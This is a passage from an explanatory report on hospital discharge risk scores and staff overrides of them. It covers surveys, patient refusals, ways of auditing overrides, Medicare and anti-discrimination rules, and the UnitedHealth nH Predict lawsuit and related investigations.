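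The system found all three broad problems from the earlier manual review: gaps in hospital care, trouble navigating clinics and services, and social difficulties. It also found seven other themes. Some of these, such as poor management of chronic lung disease, largely disappeared when the team looked only at heart failure, the one condition the manual review had covered.

In early versions, the model received only notes from the two admissions, which were not enough for it or the clinicians to determine with confidence why patients had returned. The team added consult notes, clinic notes and discharge instructions, but removed the care plan notes because they were mostly template text. Reviewers of overrides could have the same problem. If the nurse who moved Mrs Alder to the intensive tier had only ticked boxes on a template, neither a doctor nor a language model could later work out the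 reason for the move.

### What staff say about scores and what they do with them

Few hospitals publish how often staff override a discharge score. Fakha and Boonstra's summary of the outcomes reported for 21 AI tools includes readmissions, earlier diagnosis and information exchange, but not overrides. Corewell is an exception, reporting that its nurses changed about 10% of scores at first and fewer later. Kaiser published reasons for its case managers' closures but no clear rate.

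Corewell's falling rate of changed scores is hard to interpret because any of three changes could have caused it. The score may have improved, nurses may have learned to trust it, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, which would be easy to do with 30 seconds per patient.

One way to detect undue deference is to ask staff for their own rating before they see the score. Doctors at Parkland, who had not seen the model's rating, agreed with it in only 56.7% of stays. Nurses at Corewell saw the score first and left at least 90% of scores unchanged. The staff, models and rating scales differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the gap is so wide that nurses probably accept many scores they would not have given themselves. This may do little harm where the model is as accurate as the nurses, but it matters for patients like Mr Dunn, whose scores don't account for the decisive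 fact.

A log of who opened a score is even less informative. Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, reports that 78% of case managers at an unnamed American hospital were using a length-of-stay prediction by the sixth week. That figure could include case managers who looked at the prediction every morning and ignored it, as well as those who planned around it.

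Mayo surveyed staff at its regional hospital in La Crosse, where the commercial readmission tool had put purple dots on the whiteboard. Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues (2020), in *What’s in a name?*, received answers from 56 people involved with that tool, a response rate of 38%, and from 37 involved with a diabetes tool in nearby clinics. They published the two groups' answers together. These percentages combine the two versions of the survey, one of which said "artificial intelligence" and the other "augmented human intelligence":

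| Statement about AI | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I am excited about how it can help me with my job | 34% |
| It will not be able to understand my job well enough to help | 32% |
| I am worried that it will make my job more complicated | 30% |
| I routinely use it in my job | 16% |
| I am worried that it will make my job obsolete | 7% |

Only 16% of respondents said they routinely used AI, although all respondents worked where one of the two tools was on trial. Some may not have read the tool's output, and others may not have thought of it as AI because the project team had introduced it as "predictive analytics" or "cognitive computing". The survey asked about AI in general, so it cannot show whether staff trusted the readmission tool or followed its advice. The complaint that the readmission tool made much the same recommendations for very different patients is more useful evidence because it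 concerns the tool itself.

Another survey from the project, Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues' *A lesson in implementation* (2020), covered the diabetes tool used in primary care, not the hospital tool. HealthExec reported that staff there liked the idea of such support but preferred not to use the tool in daily practice, at least in the form they had tried.

Hospitals also ask staff what they think of a tool before introducing it. In *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, 59 of 64 Dutch doctors (92%) thought a tool for deciding when patients could leave intensive care might be valuable. 36% said that decision was complex, and 34% said it was not. Doctors who find the decision simple may think a score adds nothing to what they already know.

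People interviewed for *Barriers and Enablers for Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Tool* expected a heart failure readmission score to help them choose whom to see first. They thought it would be most useful throughout the stay rather than only at discharge. They also raised the question of liability if a decision conflicts with the tool and the patient is then harmed. Fear of blame could make a nurse follow a red score she disagrees with, and would make her less likely to take Mr Boyd off the list than to add Mrs Alder.

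Staff may not do what they say they will do. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports on the intentions of nurses at a Romanian hospital, where the alerts warned of patients getting sicker, not of patients who needed help with discharge. *Effects of patients’ hospital discharge preferences on uptake of clinical decision support* cites inconsistencies between the criteria surgeons say they use to discharge patients and those an algorithm infers from their decisions. A hospital that wants to know how staff treat a score therefore needs records of their decisions as well as a questionnaire.

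### Patients who decline the help

A patient on the intensive tier may refuse help and go home without it. *Investigating the Impact of Intervention Refusal on Hospital Readmission* (2017) followed 90 patients aged 65 or over from a hospital in the Los Angeles area. A randomised trial had assigned them to a social worker, who offered one or two home visits and up to four phone calls. All 90 had agreed to take part, but 28 (31.1%) never had a home visit.

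Twelve of the 28 patients said they did not need the visit, eight did not want it, and six had joined the trial hoping for usual care. The social worker could not reach the other two, so only 26 refused. When asked for more detail, seven said they felt very well, and six already had home health visits ordered and saw no need for another visitor. Kaiser's case managers closed some referrals because of the same duplication.

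Five of the patients without a visit (18.5%) returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with four of those with a visit (6.3%). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). After adjustment, patients without a visit had 6.75 times the odds of readmission, but the confidence interval ran from 1.05 to 43.5. The estimate is very unstable because the researchers fitted seven variables to nine readmissions, one of them for a planned procedure.

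The data do not show that refusal caused the higher risk, though the paper says "resulting in". About half of the patients who were not visited had a lung condition, compared with 28% of those who were, and the unvisited patients might have returned to hospital just as often with visits. One of the two patients the social worker could not reach may already have been back in hospital.

Patients' refusals also make overrides harder to count. A case manager who offers Mr Boyd the intensive service has followed the score even if he turns it down, but one who never offers it has overridden the score. Unless staff record which happened, both cases will look like a high score on which nobody acted. Staff should also record whether the patient understood the offer, because someone who feels well on the morning of discharge may not expect to struggle with the shopping three days later.

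### Why the outcome does not settle whether an override was right

An audit can sort patients into four groups by their score and by what staff did.

| | Staff arrange extra help | Staff do not |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Staff follow the score | Staff remove a patient, as with Mr Boyd |
| Low score | Staff add a patient, as with Mrs Alder | Staff follow the score, perhaps without looking further |

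The help patients received may have changed the number of readmissions in each group, so a simple count can mislead. In this invented example, staff add 100 patients with low risk scores to a service and remove 100 with high scores. The hospital observes only the readmissions in the second column. The other two columns show how many there would have been if staff had made the opposite decision, under two different assumptions.

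| Patients | Readmissions observed | Opposite decision, if help works for them | Opposite decision, if help does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 low scorers whom staff added | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 100 high scorers whom staff removed | 25 | 17 | 25 |

The hospital's records are the same whether or not help works for these patients. If it works, staff prevented eight readmissions by adding the low scorers and caused eight by removing the high scorers. If it does nothing, they wasted 100 places on the low scorers and were right to free 100 by removing the high scorers.

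Comparing patients whom staff added with other low scorers does not solve the problem, because staff choose the patients who worry them, as they did at Kaiser before the trial. Auerbach's data may show the same pattern in screening for low health literacy. During the first stay, staff had screened 32.7% of the patients whose readmissions were preventable, compared with 23.2% of the others. Staff probably screened patients who already seemed to be struggling, since the screening itself is unlikely to have caused the readmissions.

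A blinded second review avoids part of the difficulty by judging the decision instead of the outcome. A second case manager receives the record as it stood when the first one decided, without the score, the first decision or any later notes, and chooses a tier. The hospital mixes disputed cases with ordinary ones so that the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The sample should include low scorers for whom nobody did anything, because patients like Mr Dunn go unnoticed in that group. Because the French reviewers differed so widely, each case needs several reviewers who do not confer.

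Such a review can show whether other professionals would have made the same choice with the same information. It will be unfair to a nurse who acted on something she saw but did not write down. The hospital could reduce this problem by sending the second case manager to the bedside before the patient leaves, but that costs far more than reading a chart. Reviewers could also all agree and still be wrong about whether the service would have helped.

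Randomising disputed cases tests that directly. When staff want to add a low scorer to the service and going without it would also be acceptable, a computer randomly assigns the patient to receive it or not. A separate comparison would cover high scorers whom staff want to remove. Because assignment is random, the two groups in each comparison should be alike apart from the service. Researchers would compare readmissions and phone every patient to ask about unmet needs, which a readmission count would miss.

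The size of such a trial depends on how much the help reduces readmissions. The trial would need about 650 disputed patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 12%. If staff wanted to add 7% of all inpatients, the hospital would have to screen about 9,300 people to find that many, which is less than a year's admissions at the Wisconsin hospital where Holland tested the ESDP. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 16%, the trial would need about 2,900 disputed patients, and the hospital would have to screen about 41,000 people.

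The trial would have to leave out patients who would plainly be unsafe without a case manager's help, such as Ms Cole, who would go back to her car, and Mrs Alder, who cannot climb the stairs at her home. Its results would then apply only to overrides about which reasonable staff could disagree.

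## Laws, court filings and investigations on who has the final say

American law limits how far a hospital or an insurer may rely on a score, but it rarely settles whether a particular override was right. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth has revealed how the company's staff work with a prediction.

### What Medicare requires of hospitals

Hospitals that take Medicare patients must meet federal "conditions of participation", and one of these, 42 CFR 482.43, covers discharge planning. The older text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2015), required hospitals to identify early in the stay all patients likely to suffer "adverse health consequences" without adequate planning. CMS rewrote the rule in 2019 (Federal Register's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Revisions to Requirements for Discharge Planning for Hospitals* (2019)). The new version, in the Code of Federal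 Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2020), keeps that duty but opens with the patient's goals and treatment preferences. Its main requirements are:

- The hospital must evaluate every patient it identifies as at risk, and any other patient if the patient, the patient's representative or the patient's doctor asks.
- The evaluation must cover which services the patient is likely to need, including non-medical ones, and whether the patient can actually get them.
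- A registered nurse, social worker or other qualified person must carry out or supervise the evaluation.
- Staff must discuss the results with the patient and regularly check whether the plan needs to change.
- The hospital must review a representative sample of its discharge plans, including those of patients readmitted within 30 days.

The rule does not mention scores, and a hospital may use one to help identify patients at risk. But it cannot lawfully stop considering whether a patient is at risk just because her score is low. Mrs Alder's green score means only that she is unlikely to be readmitted, while the rule covers any harm to her health, including a fall on her stairs that does not lead to readmission. If she or her doctor asks for an evaluation, the hospital must provide one whatever her score.

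A ward nurse is not one of the people whose request obliges the hospital to act. But a hospital that ignored a nurse's report that Mrs Alder could not get out of bed alone would struggle to show that it was identifying patients at risk. At Faulkner Hospital, a case manager reads the chart of each patient with a low score, which fits the rule better than a system that closes the case at 9 points.

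The right to an evaluation does not include a right to a case manager. Duke's cutoff, which it based on staff time, seems compatible with the rule as long as patients below it can still get an evaluation. Hospitals have also needed written protocols for transfers since 1 July 2025, according to ICD10monitor's *New Requirements in Conditions of Participation*, but this later change has little bearing on scores.

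### Discrimination, transparency and medical devices

A federal rule adopted in 2024, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains that the term covers non-automated tools as well as software, and that any provider receiving Medicare payments must comply. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists risk assessment tools and insurers' utilization management software among the examples. The rule therefore covers both a paper copy of the ESDP and Epic's readmission model.

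The Code of Federal Regulations section *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use protected characteristics, such as age and disability, as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The ESDP uses both age and disability. A 45-year-old can score 13 points while a 40-year-old with the same findings scores 9, just below the score needed for a case manager. The rule does not automatically forbid this, but a hospital should be able to justify the difference.

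The duty to look for such tools depends on their inputs, so a hospital can meet it and still miss bias that comes from the outcome a model predicts. The general ban still applies to a score like the one Obermeyer and colleagues examined, which predicted cost and did not use race, but a hospital would probably need to audit the score's results by patient group to notice the problem. The rule was in force in February 2026, and an August copy of *45 CFR Part 92* still lists it.

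Since January 2025, separate federal transparency rules have required developers of certified record systems to show users certain facts about the predictive tools they supply, such as what data they trained a tool on and whether they tested it for fairness. The rules do not require developers to publish a model's weights. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the disclosure requirements.

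The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software.

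A score like LACE easily meets the fourth condition because a nurse can add up the points. A model with undisclosed weights is less likely to meet it. The act also exempts software for administrative support, and that exemption might cover a score used only to allocate case managers' time. In January 2026, the FDA issued revised guidance that relaxed its approach to some decision software.

### nH Predict and the Lokken case

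Medicare Advantage insurers also use predictions to plan care after discharge, when they decide whether to pay for a nursing facility and for how long. A company called naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, built nH Predict to estimate what patients will need. According to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the complaint describes a tool that compares each patient with a database of six million patients, based on diagnosis, age and living situation. Its output includes an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

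Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. The lawsuit says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility after about two and a half weeks of physical therapy, although his therapist still noted paralysed and weak muscles. He stayed until his death a year later, at a cost of about $150,000. Another patient, Dale Tetzloff, had a stroke, and his doctor recommended 100 days of care. UnitedHealth covered 20 days, and an appeal extended this to 40.

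Their families sued in November 2023, and other patients later joined them. The two sides disagree about nearly everything that matters here:

| Question | Plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth answers | Court's position so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who denies coverage? | nH Predict, in place of physicians | Only physicians, without relying on nH Predict | Undecided |
| Can staff depart from the estimate? | Only at the risk of losing their jobs | Yes, staff use clinical judgement | Undecided, but the company must produce staff evaluations and disciplinary records |
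| Are the denials usually wrong? | Yes, since appeals reverse over 90% | It denies this | Undecided |

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, makes the most specific claim about pressure on staff. It reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target, described in internal documents, of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average across many patients.

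Applying the 1% margin to an average would still restrict overrides. If a coordinator has ten patients with estimates of 20 days each, the margin allows two extra days in total. A patient who needs ten more days would exceed it unless the other nine left a combined eight days early. Staff could overrule any one patient's estimate, but not many estimates in the same direction.

In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. According to the company, doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review the patient's own clinical information. It says coordinators use nH Predict to plan for needs such as home care and safety equipment, and that in May 2023 they stopped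 using it for requests to enter a facility.

The memorandum also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs the facility, so the estimate has some influence even if a physician makes every denial. A patient whose first review is on day 12 could lose coverage on day 12, while an identical patient whose first review is on day 20 probably could not. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators make the final choice of dates. UnitedHealth Group repeated its denials in September 2026 in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

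### What the court has decided

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim's main ruling, let the plaintiffs proceed with their suit against UnitedHealth. Patients normally have to go through four levels of appeal before they can sue over a Medicare decision, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. Tunheim excused them because they had allegedly suffered harm that later payment could not repair, and because UnitedHealth had allegedly made the appeals futile by issuing a new denial after each successful appeal and paying the few claims that reached the last stages. He had to assume at that point in the case that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

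The judge dismissed five of the seven claims, including insurance bad faith and unfair competition, because federal law on Medicare Advantage overrides state law. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth states in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make coverage decisions, and the question is whether the company kept to that.

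This makes the case narrower than many headlines suggest. The plaintiffs could win by proving that nH Predict made decisions the contract reserved for people, without showing that its estimates were inaccurate. UnitedHealth could win even if its physicians had wrongly denied care. The case would be hardest to judge if a clinician signed every decision but felt unable to depart from the estimate.

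In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, its intended benefits and the company's internal oversight of it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) also covers performance evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. Elkins did not require the source code or underlying data, and she left the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage for later.

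The case is still at an early stage, and no court has yet certified it as a class action. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The amendment adds a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits damages claims that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that this defence came more than a year late.

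### What the Senate investigation found

In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers deny post-acute care. Elkins cited its finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. According to the report, the rate rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022.

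The increase is a good reason to investigate, but like the before-and-after studies of hospital scores, it does not show the effect of the software alone, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff, procedures and software together. The company was already using nH Predict in 2020, so something else must have changed between then and 2022, such as how strictly staff applied it, which requests they reviewed, or how the pandemic affected demand for nursing-facility beds. Elkins cited the report to decide which documents were relevant, and her citation is not a ruling that nH Predict caused the denials.

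### Why reversals do not give an error rate

The "90% error rate" that news reports often attribute to nH Predict describes the outcomes of appealed denials. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* repeats the figure from the lawsuit, along with the lawsuit's claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 0.2% of denials led to an appeal, 1,000 denials would produce two appeals, and the 90% figure would provide almost no evidence about the other 998 denials.

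A report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

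Of every 1,000 denials, 180 were appealed and 171 of those were reversed. Nobody challenged the other 820, and the overall error rate depends on how many of them were wrong. The calculation below counts every reversal as an error and every denial upheld on appeal as correct.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 30% | 42% |
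| 95% | 95% |

Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the unappealed denials better founded than the others. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them. Mr Dunn could not read the denial letter without help. A reversal does not prove that the denial was a mistake, because a doctor may have sent in missing records or the insurer may have found it cheaper to pay than to argue.

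The 95% reversal rate on appeal is still troubling, because insurers do not give way to everyone who appeals. According to the American Hospital Association, a companion report found that they reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, accused the inspector general of ignoring wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care. Those variations could justify careful review, but they do not explain the 95% rate.

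naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. This is not a test of nH Predict, because by UnitedHealth's account coordinators had stopped using it for admission requests a year earlier. But if that account is correct, physicians made these denials without the tool, and a physician's review did not prevent a very high reversal rate.

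### The individual patient and the two kinds of override

Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. According to Medscape, they may not substitute an algorithm for this assessment, and a physician or other suitable professional must review a denial. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that software could help predict a length of stay, but that the prediction alone could not justify ending post-acute care and the patient had to be reassessed first.

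Since January 2026, the WISeR pilot in traditional Medicare has used AI to review requests for certain items, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, in six states. As a similar safeguard, licensed clinicians must make every decision not to pay, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Suppose Mrs Alder has a UnitedHealth plan, and nH Predict estimates that she will need 12 days in the nursing facility. On day 12 she still cannot climb her stairs. Her coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to a medical director. The estimate alone cannot end her coverage. Her difficulty with the stairs is also not enough to extend it, because Medicare pays for a facility only if she needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can, in practice, get it only there. A medical director could review her case closely and still lawfully refuse more days, even though going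 home would be unsafe.

| | Hospital planning tier | Medicare Advantage coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule the prediction? | Ward staff, a case manager or the team | A coordinator can approve more care, but only a physician can deny it |
| Who pays for extra help? | The hospital, in staff time | The insurer |
| Who bears the cost if help is refused? | The patient, and the hospital if a readmission adds to its penalty | The patient, who pays or goes without |
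| What can the patient do? | Ask for an evaluation, or contest the discharge itself | Appeal the denial |

An insurer has a much stronger financial reason than a hospital to discourage overrides that add care. A few phone calls take up some of a hospital case manager's time, while KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* puts the average payment for a nursing-facility stay in traditional Medicare at $16,000. A hospital's main reason to discourage such overrides is that each added patient takes a place from someone else.

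Patients have stronger formal rights against the insurer than against the hospital. If the insurer stops paying for a stay, Mrs Alder can appeal to an independent review organisation, ask that organisation to reconsider, and then go to an administrative law judge and the Medicare Appeals Council. She also receives a written notice, so she knows there is a decision to challenge. Hospitals don't have to notify patients of their planning tier, so although Mr Dunn can ask for an evaluation, he may never learn that a score put him on the routine tier.
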